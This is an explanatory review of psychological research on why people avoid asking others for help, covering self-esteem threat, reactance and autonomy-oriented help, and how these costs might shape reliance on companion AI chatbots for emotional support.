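# Help-Seeking Costs and Reliance on Companion AI for Emotional Support

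## What counts as relying on companion AI for emotional support?

Companion AI is any conversational AI system that people use for company or emotional support. For example, a woman is awake at midnight, upset after a quarrel with her sister. She could message a friend, but she leaned on the same friend last week, and she would have to admit that she is still upset over something small. She types it all out to a chatbot instead.

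In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about this kind of use and identified four features that draw people to chatbots: constant availability, anonymity, freedom from judgement, and not burdening another person. Availability is a practical matter, while the other three concern what people expect to lose by asking someone for help, such as self-esteem, standing, independence or freedom from debt to the helper. These expected losses are help-seeking costs. The main theory of them comes from the social psychologist Arie Nadler and colleagues, who ran experiments on people helping other people.

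The cost hypothesis extends the idea to machines. Asking people for help is costly and the cost of asking a machine seems low, so those who face the highest costs when asking people should rely on machines most.

"Rely" could describe the woman's choice tonight, a habit of an hour every evening, or a state in which she no longer talks to her friend at all and cannot cut down on using the AI. Researchers have tended to mix these meanings, although evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

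### Kinds of companion AI and how many people use them

Dedicated companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, give the user a persona to talk to, which may be a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Purpose-built support tools are mental health chatbots, which typically lead the user through mood tracking or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle almost any task, and people also talk to them about their troubles.

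*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes people turning to both companion apps and general assistants for support. Some researchers study a narrower group. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), for instance, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions about intimacy, which leaves out someone who asks ChatGPT how to get through a bad week. For the cost hypothesis, it makes more sense to define companion AI by its use than by its label, because someone who wants support at midnight will probably type into whatever is already on their phone.

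The kind of system still matters. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their AI companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The software may not be the cause of this gap, since people who want a close bond may be the ones who install Replika. Either way, findings about Replika users are a poor guide to ChatGPT users.

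It is hard to tell how many people use each kind for emotional support, because most published figures count users for all purposes. Chamie (2026), in *Chatbots & AI Companions*, puts the number of people who use any sort of generative AI at about one billion, or 12% of the world's population. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025 (cited in Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). Among dedicated apps, Character.AI had 21 million user accounts to sell at its bankruptcy auction in December 2026, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), though some of those accounts may be dormant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give a total of hundreds of millions of users for Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI together, but My AI is part of a messaging app, and many of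 its users may never have looked for a companion. Even fewer totals are available for purpose-built support tools.

Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* gives an estimate that more than half of American teenagers regularly use companion chatbots, and Kirk and colleagues mention reports as high as 70%. The two figures may differ only in whether they include teenagers who tried one once or twice. Neither figure separates teenagers who wanted comfort from those who wanted entertainment.

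### Source choice, intensity of use and over-reliance

Source choice is whether a person takes a problem to an AI system, to another person or to nobody. Intensity of use is how often and how long a person uses an AI system for support. Over-reliance is harmful use that the person cannot easily reduce or that replaces human help they need.

The cost hypothesis applies most directly to which source of support a person chooses. If the woman finds it hard to message the friend at midnight and easy to message the chatbot, she will choose the chatbot. How much she uses it over the following months also depends on how often she is upset, whether the exchanges help, how much time she has, and whether the app's makers built it to prolong conversations. A person who dreads asking for help may have few troubles and open a chatbot twice a year, while someone who tells friends everything may spend three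 hours a day with a Character.AI persona because it is fun.

Heavy use isn't necessarily over-reliance either. *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps* quotes a reviewer who valued the chatbot as a way of "not overburdening my friends or family". The reviewer said they could check in 20 times a day to track their mood or get a suggested exercise. Fear of burdening others made the app attractive, and it may also explain the 20 check-ins, which few people would ask of a friend. Yet the reviewer mentions no harm. Calling this over-reliance would require knowing whether the reviewer could stop using the app and what they would do without it.

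What people would do without the chatbot matters because they might otherwise ask nobody for support. Someone who uses it instead of talking to a friend may lose something, but someone who would otherwise have told nobody loses no human help and may benefit. Huang and colleagues found people using chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, and some of those conversations presumably took place.

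A factor that affects where people seek support can raise the amount of over-reliance in a population without making any single user more prone to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people with high help-seeking costs turn to a chatbot, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that one in twenty users comes to over-rely on it regardless of those costs. Over-reliance then affects 2% of people with high costs and 1% of the others, because more of the first group use a chatbot. A researcher who surveyed only users would correctly find no link between costs and over-reliance, while one who surveyed the whole population would correctly find a link.

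### How researchers measure each outcome

To study how people choose a source of support, researchers often measure intentions by describing a problem and asking respondents where they would take it. The method is cheap and lets researchers vary the helper while keeping the problem the same. But respondents are calm and the problem is imagined, so they may choose differently when they are actually upset. People also report their own motives unreliably. Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a study of Character.AI users in which just under 12% named companionship as their main motive, yet more than 80% of the chat sessions that users donated revolved around emotional and social support. (Only 244 of the 1,131 participants donated chats, so part of the gap may come from who agreed to share.) A more basic limit of surveys that recruit only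 users is that they leave out people who avoided AI and called a friend instead. Ciriello and colleagues, for example, questioned only active users of AI companions.

Session logs are the best record of intensity because they give the number, length and timing of conversations without depending on anyone's memory. They show much less about what the use means to the person. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a more central role in managing emotions. One company's logs also leave out what the user does elsewhere, such as phoning a friend afterwards or using a rival app. Privacy can limit the data further, as it did for Sharma and colleagues, who could analyse only single transcripts and so could not follow a person from week to week. Combining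 logs with questionnaires helps. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised study that did this over several weeks, with results that varied by how people used the chatbot and by who they were.

Researchers usually measure over-reliance with a dependence scale, which adds up respondents' ratings of a list of statements. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers either adapt scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet, or write their own. The scales they write themselves may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, which means needing the tool to get things done. Other scales mostly measure the user's bond with the AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants.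 Its items cover emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Someone could score high on closeness and still be able to stop using the AI without difficulty.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" interchangeably, sometimes without defining them. The labels could be misleading, as one study of "reliance" was about emotional bonding and one of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Almost all the studies were surveys, most collected data at only one point in time, and 20 of the 37 sampled college or university students.

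Even a scale with a clear definition may not match what users mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used general chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but as a group those 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants used the word to mean constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing over tasks. Emotional support played a small part. On a five-point item about using chatbots to manage their feelings, the self-described dependents gave a median answer of 2, against 1 for the rest. A young adult who reports being dependent on AI may well mean that they rely on it for tasks such as writing essays. It is hard to tell from these results whether the scales miss a real form of dependence or people use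 the word loosely.

### Attachment, addiction and over-reliance

In a 2026 critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined the stronger claims. Such reviews interpret studies without pooling their numbers. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) sets out the review's definitions. In psychology, an attachment bond means that a person wants to stay close to another, turns to them in distress, treats them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means that a person loses control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities, or carries on despite conflict and harm.

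The reviewers then examined the measurements in 12 original studies of robots and chatbots published between 2010 and 2025. They concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People did form bonds that mattered to them, but their involvement varied widely, and no single path led from warm feelings to disorder. In one of the studies, a survey of student Replika users, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported might be a sign that people turn to Replika in distress, but it is not evidence of the other three functions of attachment, let alone of lost control.

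The review covers only 12 studies, two of them preprints, and the reviewers call their set non-exhaustive. The logs of the original search had not survived, so the team had to check every source again. Some people may still be addicted even though the review did not show addiction. Researchers at Drexel University found addiction-like behaviour and struggles to quit in teenagers' Reddit posts. Harvard D3 summarises an argument by the researcher Julian De Freitas that AI companions encourage attachment unusually strongly because they offer instant access and steady affirmation with little risk of rejection. This is a good reason to expect attachment, but it doesn't establish whether the bonds meet all four criteria.

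Other researchers share the reviewers' caution. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impairment in users' lives. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, covers 51 papers and uses "dependence" only for impaired control or harm to everyday functioning. Yan rates none of the 22 empirical studies among them as strong evidence about causes.

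"Over-reliance" is therefore a safer word than "addiction" for this harm. "Addiction" means a clinical disorder, which the evidence does not yet support for companion AI. Someone over-relies on a chatbot if they are worse off because they cannot easily cut down or because they go without human help they need. Research on AI also uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting a system's answers without checking them, and Yan uses the word that way. Yan's nearest term for the harm meant here is "dysregulated dependence", but that emphasizes lost control, which is only part of the harm. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every week for two years instead of seeing a doctor about depression might be able to stop tomorrow, and so not be addicted, but may still be badly off.

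## Why do people avoid asking for help they need?

Nadler (2020) argues in *Social Psychology of Helping Relations* that people would often rather live with a problem than let others think them less competent. Nadler gives the examples of a new employee who is stuck on a problem but turns down a colleague's offer of help, and a student who is falling behind but never speaks to the teacher. In both cases the help is free and close at hand, so structural barriers such as price or waiting time cannot explain the reluctance.

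In 1982 Jeffrey Fisher, Arie Nadler and Sheryle Whitcher-Alagna reviewed the research on how people react to help and compared four explanations for unpleasant reactions: equity and indebtedness, reactance, attribution, and threat to self-esteem. They then built a model around threat to self-esteem.

### Four explanations for unwelcome help

Equity theories assume that people dislike relationships in which one side gives more than the other. Help creates such an imbalance, and the recipient feels indebted until they can give something back. Greenberg and Saxe (1975), in *Importance of Locus of Help Initiation and Type of Outcome*, tested whether asking adds to the debt. They had 149 students imagine needing a library book for a history paper when another student had already borrowed it. Some read that they phoned the other student to ask for it, some that he offered it, and some that he brought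 it over after they had said no. In half the stories, the book saved them five hours of work. In the other half, it was useless, and the lender thought he had done badly in an exam after losing notes he had left inside it.

Students who imagined asking to borrow a book felt more obliged to help the lender later than students who imagined accepting an offer to lend it. On a ten-point scale, the averages were 6.36 and 5.88 when the book was useful, and 6.38 and 4.80 when it was useless. Asking seems to make people feel indebted even when the help is useless, at least in imagined situations.

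Reactance theory holds that people value their freedom and resist restrictions on it. A favour can restrict that freedom by creating an obligation. Greenberg and Saxe describe an experiment by Brehm and Cole (1966), who did people an unrequested favour when it was important for them to be free of obligations. These people were less willing to do something in return than people who had received no favour, which is the opposite of what equity theory predicts.

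Attribution theories are about how people explain events. A recipient may wonder why the helper helped. Schopler (1970) used this idea to reinterpret Brehm and Cole's result, arguing that the favour was so unusual that people attributed it to the donor's own motives and felt no duty to repay it. Recipients may also wonder why they needed help. If anyone would fail at the task alone, needing help is no sign of weakness, but someone who sees everyone else managing is likely to blame themselves.

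In the fourth account, people care about help largely because of what it implies about them. Their self-esteem is threatened when they expect that asking for or receiving help will show them to be inadequate. Fisher and his co-authors favoured this account because it can explain much of what the other three do. Debt is unpleasant partly because it conflicts with seeing oneself as self-reliant, and a loss of freedom can make people feel less capable of running their own lives. Blaming oneself for needing help is already a threat to self-esteem. The account also allows for pleasant reactions, since help can make people feel valued.

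Two studies in *Effects of Opportunity to Reciprocate and Self-Esteem on Help-Seeking Behavior* (1985) support the claim about debt. In the first, people with higher self-esteem were more committed to the norm that one should return help. The second measured actual requests, and people with high self-esteem who saw no chance of returning the favor asked for help least. Debt apparently bothered people with high self-esteem most, as one would expect if it is unpleasant partly because it affects how people see themselves.

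*Feeling Gratitude and Depletion*, which deals with help between colleagues, argues that the norm of reciprocity is a better guide than self-esteem to how people feel straight after a single episode of help. Nelson-Le Gall (1985), in *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning*, found no widely accepted theory of help-seeking and described a rival approach that explains it through social norms about who may depend on whom. But in research on reactions to help, Shell and Eisenberg (1992), in *A developmental model of recipients' reactions to aid*, called the self-esteem model the dominant theoretical framework.

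### How the threat-to-self-esteem model works

According to the model, help usually both supports and threatens the recipient. It means that someone cares and the problem gets smaller, but also that the recipient has failed to cope alone and now depends on someone better placed. Which effect is stronger depends on the help, the helper and the recipient.

Asking for some kinds of help exposes a lack of ability. Greenberg and Saxe's students liked the man who lent them a book more when they had asked for it than when he had offered it. Broll and colleagues (1974) had found the reverse among people working on a difficult logic problem, who liked a consultant less when they had asked for help than when they had been offered it. Greenberg and Saxe's explanation was that asking the consultant meant admitting that the consultant was better at logic, whereas the lender just happened to have the book.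 The experiments also differed in method, because Broll's participants faced a real task and Greenberg and Saxe's read a story. Help also tends to emphasize people's dependence when it gives them the full solution rather than the tools to solve the problem themselves.

People prefer to ask someone who is older, competent and obliged to help, according to evidence reviewed by Nelson-Le Gall. Pupils in peer tutoring schemes may feel that asking costs them more, particularly when the tutor is their own age or younger. Anderson and Williams (1996) surveyed 465 nurses and support staff for *Interpersonal, job, and individual factors related to helping processes at work*, and linked the quality of working relationships to how costly people judged asking to be.

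Whether people avoid asking for help depends partly on their self-esteem and on how important the problem is to their self-image. A problem is ego-central if it involves an ability or trait that their self-image is based on. Needing help with a letter in French threatens a professional translator's self-image more than a plumber's.

When help feels more supportive than threatening, people feel better about themselves and are more willing to ask again, but they can also put less effort into the problem themselves. When it feels more threatening, they feel worse, avoid asking, and try to regain their independence by working on the problem alone, which researchers call self-help. This can lead them to put in more effort.

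Fisher and his co-authors were mainly explaining reactions to help that had already arrived. The model also applies to asking, because people can foresee how help will make them feel and stay silent to avoid that feeling. Asking is also hard in itself, because the person has to admit the difficulty out loud and may be refused. According to a World Economic Forum article (2022), "it can't hurt to ask" is wrong because rejection can be painful. Someone who cannot face asking a relative for a loan may end up with an expensive payday loan instead.

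### Experiments on asking and receiving

Tessler and Schwartz, in *Help seeking, self-esteem, and achievement motivation* (1972), studied what makes people willing to ask for help. They had 48 female undergraduates identify neurotic behaviour in recorded conversations. The women believed they were doing badly and that a set of guidelines could help, and the researchers recorded who consulted the guidelines. To make the task ego-central, the researchers told participants that performance depended on their mental health and intelligence.

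The women sought help more when they could reasonably blame their failure on something other than themselves. Women with high self-esteem also sought it more when the task had little to do with how they saw themselves, but this made no reliable difference for women with low self-esteem. When the task was central to how they saw themselves, women with low self-esteem sought more help than women with high self-esteem. Women with a weaker drive to achieve also sought more help. The help was only a set of guidelines, so there was no helper to look down on the women for using it, although they may have cared what the experimenter thought.

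Shapiro (1978), in *Help Seeking*, used a similar task to separate the embarrassment of failing from the embarrassment of asking. He varied whether other people could see how participants performed and whether other people could see them consult the guidelines. Participants were most likely to seek help when others could see their performance but not their use of the guidelines, which let them improve a public result without anyone learning how they had done it. The threat to self-esteem evidently includes the fear of looking inadequate to others as well as to oneself.

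Who gives the help can change how people feel afterwards. Fisher and Nadler (1974), in *The Effect of Similarity Between Donor and Recipient on Recipient's Reactions*, varied whether participants received aid and whether the potential donor was similar or dissimilar to them. Aid from a similar person lowered participants' self-confidence and their situational self-esteem, meaning how they felt about themselves at that moment. Aid from a dissimilar person raised both.

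Fisher and Nadler explained this with social comparison theory, which holds that people judge their abilities against those of people like themselves. If a similar person has help to spare, that suggests the recipient should have managed too. Comparison explains why aid from a dissimilar person did no harm, but it doesn't by itself explain why that aid raised self-esteem. The model can explain the increase, because the supportive side of the help remains without the unflattering comparison. Participants also rated donors more favourably than people who gave nothing, so a person can apparently like a helper and still feel worse about themselves.

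Two years later, in *Effect of donor resources on recipient self-esteem and self-help*, Fisher and Nadler (1976) put participants in a simulated stock market with a partner who had either few resources or many. Participants who received aid from a poor partner saw themselves more positively than those whose poor partner gave nothing, and they did less to help themselves afterwards. Participants who received aid from a rich partner saw themselves less positively than those whose rich partner gave nothing, and they tended to do more to help themselves.

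The extra effort after aid from a rich donor was only a tendency, so this half of the result is weaker. Still, the pattern fits the prediction that help that feels threatening pushes people back towards coping alone. The participants who felt best about the aid tried less afterwards, so how help feels is a poor measure of what it does for someone's independence.

Nadler (1987), in *Determinants of help seeking behaviour*, combined the factors in one experiment and measured whether people actually asked for help. Participants worked on difficult anagrams in a 2 × 2 × 2 design in which the helper was similar or dissimilar to them, the task was ego-central or not, and they had high or low self-esteem. The results supported Nadler's predictions that people would ask least when they needed a similar person's help with an ego-central task, and that those with high self-esteem would hold back most.

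These findings suggest why the woman who had quarrelled with her sister might hesitate to message her friend. The friend is probably a lot like her, and may have a sister too. If the woman prides herself on getting on with her family, the quarrel is also an ego-central problem. Nadler's results suggest that this combination makes it hardest to ask for help, although solving an anagram is very different from dealing with a family quarrel.

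### Does high or low self-esteem make asking harder?

Nadler and others favoured consistency as the explanation for why confident people find it harder to ask for help. On this account, new information about oneself hurts if it contradicts what one already believes. Needing help therefore clashes with the beliefs of people who see themselves as capable and self-reliant. People who already think they are not very good at things learn nothing new about themselves by asking, so asking hurts them less.

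The rival explanation, vulnerability, is that people with low self-esteem have few good beliefs about themselves to fall back on, so each further sign of inadequacy does more damage. If so, they would avoid asking for help more often than confident people do. This is at least as intuitive as the consistency explanation, which predicts the opposite.

Nelson-Le Gall concluded that the research up to 1985 generally favoured consistency, and cited Tessler and Schwartz's experiment as an example. Her summary of the experiment is slightly too broad. She reports that participants with low self-esteem sought help sooner and more often, but Tessler and Schwartz found a difference in the amount of help sought only when the task was ego-central. Nadler's 1987 experiment was also designed around threatening conditions. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that high self-esteem deters people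 from asking for help when the problem involves something they are proud of.

Nelson-Le Gall also points out that asking for help can make students more confident, because those who ask may learn more and get better marks. A survey that found confident students asking more often would therefore not prove that confidence makes asking easier.

Research on psychological help offers some support for the vulnerability hypothesis. *Factors Affecting Willingness to Receive Online Counseling* reports that people were less willing to have online counselling if they had more self-stigma, the loss of self-worth that people associate with needing a professional. The paper suggests that people who have absorbed society's prejudices avoid counselling to protect an already fragile self-esteem. But someone with generally high self-esteem can still feel that seeing a counsellor would be shameful, so we can't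 tell from self-stigma scores whether people with low or high self-esteem are more sensitive about seeking help.

Each explanation could be right about a different kind of problem. A confident person taking an anagram test has a good record to protect, while a depressed person may already feel worthless and dread having someone else confirm it. The choice between the explanations matters for the cost hypothesis because they differ on who has the most to lose by asking another person for help.

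### The need to belong and the need for independence

In his 2020 book, Nadler treats the threat to self-esteem as part of a broader account, in which two needs explain why people both seek help and avoid it. The need to belong encourages people to ask, because giving and accepting help is part of what holds friendships, families and groups together. The need for independence discourages them, because coping alone is a sign of strength and competence, and helping others raises the helper's prestige. Nadler illustrates this double standard with a poem by Adam Lindsay Gordon, which recommends "Helping every feeble neighbour, / Seeking help from none".

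The balance between the needs for belonging and independence shifts over a lifetime. Young children depend on the people closest to them, and adolescents strongly want to be independent of those same people. Belonging becomes more important again in adulthood, as people form relationships and families. In old age, illness and frailty make independence a pressing concern. A teenager may therefore refuse help to gain independence, while an eighty-year-old may refuse it to stay independent.

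This account suits emotional support better than the early experiments do. Getting help with an anagram is useful, but it does little to strengthen a relationship. Telling a friend about a quarrel expresses closeness, and the friend may be hurt to learn later that she wasn't told. Asking for emotional support therefore offers closeness as a reward, which was largely missing from the laboratory.

The two-needs account's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can attribute asking for help to a stronger need to belong and not asking to a stronger need for independence. The account makes a testable prediction only when researchers say in advance which need a situation will strengthen. The older model made such a prediction, which was that people would ask least when the task was ego-central and the helper was similar to them.

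How much people value independence also depends on culture. Nadler (2002), in *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations*, links the low opinion of dependence to Western societies that prize individual achievement, and Nelson-Le Gall notes that most theories of help-seeking rest on Western values. But people outside the West can also be reluctant to seek help. *Mental health malleability beliefs and help-seeking intentions among Chinese college students* describes how people in China may see seeking psychological help as a sign of incompetence or a loss of face.

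### From anagrams to grief and loneliness

The early experiments are a narrow base for a theory of emotional support. They used anagrams, stock market games and judgements about strangers' neuroses, mostly with college students. Nelson-Le Gall objected in 1985 that these tasks were novel and unconnected to what people normally do, and that a near stranger usually judged the result. She was worried about applying the findings to schools, but the objection is stronger for grief or loneliness. Unlike someone stuck on an anagram, which has a right answer and is soon forgotten, a bereaved person may need help for months and may not know what kind to ask for.

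The samples were also small. If Tessler and Schwartz's 48 women were spread evenly across the combinations of high and low self-esteem, central and peripheral task, and internal and external blame, each combination had only six people. Results about how several factors interact are especially unreliable with so few participants. Nadler's 1987 findings agree with theirs on the role of self-esteem in ego-central tasks, which makes a chance result less likely, but both experiments used the same sort of artificial problem.

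Surveys about psychological help are more directly relevant and have larger samples. *Self-Stigma, Social Stigma, and Attitudes Toward Seeking Psychological Help Among University Students* (Sancaktar, Demir and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 457 undergraduates in Türkiye and found that students with more self-stigma tended to have less favourable attitudes to seeking help, with a correlation of −0.23. *The impact of self-stigma on college students' attitudes toward professional psychological help-seeking* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 574 students and found an effect in the same direction, with a standardised coefficient of −0.13.

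The links run in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means self-stigma accounts for about 5% of the differences in attitude between students. Both surveys measured attitudes, not whether anyone went to a counsellor, and neither covered the decision to confide in a friend.

Self-stigma may matter more for people in serious distress. *Cultural stigma, psychological distress and help-seeking*, a study from Lebanon, found that highly distressed people were less likely to seek help if their self-stigma was moderate or high. Research cited in *Mental health malleability beliefs* suggests that self-stigma predicts help-seeking attitudes and intentions more strongly than public stigma does. If so, people avoid seeking help more because of how they would see themselves than because of what others would think, and keeping the request secret would remove only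 part of the deterrent.

Evidence on support outside the clinic is thinner. In *No Assistance Desired*, Cavallo and Hirniak ran five investigations of support in close relationships and found that people's willingness to ask for it depended on how much self-esteem they thought the other person had. Features of the helper evidently matter in real relationships too, although the feature here is perceived self-esteem rather than similarity to the person in need.

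*When Is Humiliation More Intense* examined a more painful situation. An audience's laughter made people report more humiliation, but help after the incident did not reduce it. Citing Nadler's work, the paper suggests that the help may have made people feel dependent and inferior, though the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the unexpected result. The help may instead have been too little to undo the humiliation.

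Baker (2025) raises a more general objection in *The Right Support*, arguing that researchers are too quick to blame self-esteem threat when help has bad effects, since some help is just bad. *Dysfunctional Social Support* notes that the harm is typically found with support people actually received, and much less with support they believed was available. People tend to imagine that available support will be useful, while real support may be clumsy or badly timed.

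Someone might avoid asking because they expect the answer to be useless. The woman's friend may always take the sister's side, or offer advice when the woman only wants to complain. Asking would then waste her time and might make her angry, but it wouldn't hurt her self-esteem. Baker's results are consistent with both explanations. In a five-week survey of 99 employees, the perceived quality of help, people's need to feel competent and their sense of status were all important for well-being at work.

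### How people misjudge the cost of asking

The theory concerns what people expect to lose, which they can misjudge. Xuan Zhao, a social psychologist at Stanford, describes several experiments on this in Stanford News' *Asking for help is hard, but people want to help more*. Participants asked for or offered help face to face, or imagined or remembered doing so. Those who needed help underestimated how willing others would be to help and how good helpers would feel afterwards, and overestimated the inconvenience to helpers. They made these errors with friends as well as strangers. Earlier work by Frank Flynn and colleagues found that people overestimate how often others will turn down direct requests.

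Researchers disagree about why people agree to help so often. One explanation is that refusing is awkward, and people who ask don't realise how hard it is to say no. Zhao thinks that most helpers want to help, and Zhao's finding that helpers felt better than people expected supports this view. The fear of burdening helpers is partly justified if they agree because they feel pressured, but it is mostly mistaken if they enjoy helping.

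Zhao's research mainly covered everyday requests that the other person could clearly meet. A friend who gladly listens once may feel differently about the fifth call in a week, so people with lasting problems may judge the burden of their requests more accurately than her participants did.

Asking for help can also actually lower a person's standing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) describes an experiment in which participants dealt with someone they expected to do well or badly at a task, and half received a request for help from that person. The request raised participants' opinion of someone they expected to do well and lowered their opinion of someone they expected to do badly. Zhao mentions research in which asking for advice made people seem more competent, but that benefit may go mainly to people who already look competent. People who already look less capable may therefore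 be right to worry that asking will make them seem inadequate.

Helpers also make mistakes. In *Why didn't you just ask?* (2010), cited in *Empathy Gaps Between Helpers and Help-Seekers*, Vanessa Bohns and Frank Flynn argued that people underestimate how uncomfortable it is to seek help. Helpers may therefore expect anyone in need to speak up. The woman's friend might be happy to talk at midnight but assume that all is well if she hears nothing.

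## How does a threat to autonomy differ from a threat to self-esteem?

Suppose the woman does message her friend, who replies within a minute with a finished apology for her to send to her own sister. She may feel no less capable but still dislike being told what to say. A threat to self-esteem concerns what help implies about a person, whereas a threat to autonomy is the expectation that help will reduce one's control, freedom of choice or ability to cope alone.

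"Autonomy threat" combines reactance, loss of perceived control, and dependence on a helper who supplies complete solutions. These overlap, but a person can experience one without the others.

### Reactance, perceived control and dependence

According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people first notice a threat to their freedom and then feel driven to restore it. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this two-step process in an online experiment with 955 people and found that it fitted the data better than the alternatives. The woman shows reactance if she deletes the apology her friend suggested and writes her own simply because the friend told her what to send.

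Perceived control is the belief that one can influence what happens. Nadler and Fisher (1986) included it alongside self-esteem in their theory of how people react to help. People can lose this belief even when nobody restricts their choices. If the friend quietly phones the sister and smooths things over, the woman is as free as before, but she may feel that she had no influence on the outcome.

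Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder argue in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* that people value the perception of control and are reluctant to give it up. They also argue that passive or submissive people, who are commonly thought to have given up on control, may be trying to keep a sense of it by adapting themselves to the world, for instance by siding with someone powerful. A person who lets a friend take over therefore does not necessarily feel helpless.

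Perceived control may also explain how people respond to help that makes them feel bad. In Fisher and Nadler's stock market experiment, people who received aid from a rich partner tended to do more to help themselves afterwards. The extra effort makes sense only if they believed it could improve their results. Someone without that belief might feel just as bad about the aid and keep accepting it.

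Dependence means relying on someone else to solve the problem, and its main drawback appears later. The friend's apology may work, but the woman will be no better prepared for the next quarrel. From 1997 onwards, Nadler made this kind of dependence central to the theory by distinguishing help that leaves people able to cope alone from help that doesn't.

### Feeling competent but controlled, or inadequate but free

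A widow is managing well, but her son has taken over her bank account and decides which visitors she is up to seeing. She doesn't doubt her own abilities and thinks he is fussing. Her self-esteem is intact, but she has lost control over parts of her life.

A man tells a bereavement group that he still cries at work a year after his brother's death, although everyone else seems to be coping. The group listens and gives no advice. He feels weak, but he is as free as before. Keeping his grief private might have spared him the embarrassment, but privacy would not help the widow.

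Baker measured the two threats separately in an experiment with 1,163 undergraduates, who imagined a colleague helping them with a task at work. In some versions the colleague taught them how to do it, and in others the colleague took over. When the colleague took over, students expected to feel less competent, by 0.42 points on a five-point scale, and less autonomous, by 0.36 points. Each rating separately predicted whether they would accept the help, and autonomy was the stronger predictor.

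The students also expected less autonomy if the colleague seemed to be helping in order to look good. But it made no difference to the autonomy they expected whether they had asked for the help or the colleague had offered it. This contradicted Baker's prediction and is hard to reconcile with reactance theory, since unrequested help should feel more intrusive. Perhaps an offer leaves people free to say no. Unrequested help might still threaten self-esteem, as a researcher who worked on a study of workplace helping suggests in an article by Maryland Smith (2021), the University of Maryland's business school.

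Baker's students imagined their reactions and rated autonomy, competence and acceptance in one sitting. Those who disliked the help for some other reason may have rated it lower on all three. The experiment shows that a helper taking over affects both threats, but it is weaker evidence that either threat makes people refuse help.

### Autonomy-oriented and dependency-oriented help

Autonomy-oriented help gives recipients the tools to solve the problem themselves. It is usually partial and temporary, like a hint or a set of instructions, and it implies that the recipient is capable. Dependency-oriented help provides the full solution, which implies that the recipient could not have contributed much.

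Emotional support can be autonomy-oriented or dependency-oriented. Suppose a man keeps quarrelling with his partner about money. A friend gives autonomy-oriented help by helping him work out what worries him and how he might raise it with her. Telling him exactly what message to send is dependency-oriented help, and so is soothing him after every quarrel if he never learns to calm himself or settle the argument.

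Soothing is a less clear case than dictating a message. The man's quarrels might end if he learned to talk about money, but no one can undo a bereaved person's loss, and comfort may be the only help there is. Even for the man, being soothed once may let him think clearly enough to use advice.

Relying on someone for comfort doesn't have to reduce autonomy in every sense. *On the benefits of giving as well as receiving autonomy support* (2006) found that people whose close friends supported their autonomy also relied on those friends more emotionally. Autonomy here means acting by one's own choice, as in self-determination theory. Someone who freely chooses to rely on a friend can be autonomous in this sense while being less self-reliant.

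### Nadler's model of help between groups

In 2002 Nadler proposed a model of when people accept dependency-oriented help from a group with higher status than their own. It builds on social identity theory, according to which people base their view of themselves partly on the groups they belong to. Accepting help from a higher-status group can imply that one's own group is dependent and inferior. The model applies only when people think of themselves as members of a group.

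Lower-status people's willingness to seek help depends largely on whether they see the difference in status as legitimate (deserved) and stable (unlikely to change). Those who see it as both have already accepted their lower position, so depending on others implies nothing unwelcome about them. A full solution is also useful, so Nadler expected them to be fairly willing to seek and accept one.

People who consider the status difference between groups illegitimate and unstable want equality and think they can get it. Depending on the higher-status group conflicts with that aim, so they can be expected to avoid dependency-oriented help. If they need help too badly to refuse, they may accept only autonomy-oriented help, or insist on a lasting relationship in which they can give something back.

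Nadler expected higher-status groups to prefer giving dependency-oriented help because it preserves their advantage, especially when they feel they are losing it. Nadler also expected them to be reluctant to accept help from lower-status groups unless they need it badly or it concerns something unimportant to them. Help with a car stuck in mud is easier to accept than financial advice. Nadler did not deny that helpers may also act out of empathy.

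### How well the model has held up

Nadler wrote in 2002 that the hypotheses "await direct empirical support", and offered only four preliminary studies from Israel. In two of them, with 60 students each, participants watched a video of a 12-year-old girl who had failed a course. Some heard that her father was a lawyer and others that he was a school janitor. When the girl asked for help, students in the first study expected the lawyer's daughter to do better in the course than the janitor's daughter, with average ratings of 4.6 and 3.4. When she didn't ask, their expectations for the two daughters did not differ reliably. Asking for help was therefore riskier for the poorer girl's reputation.

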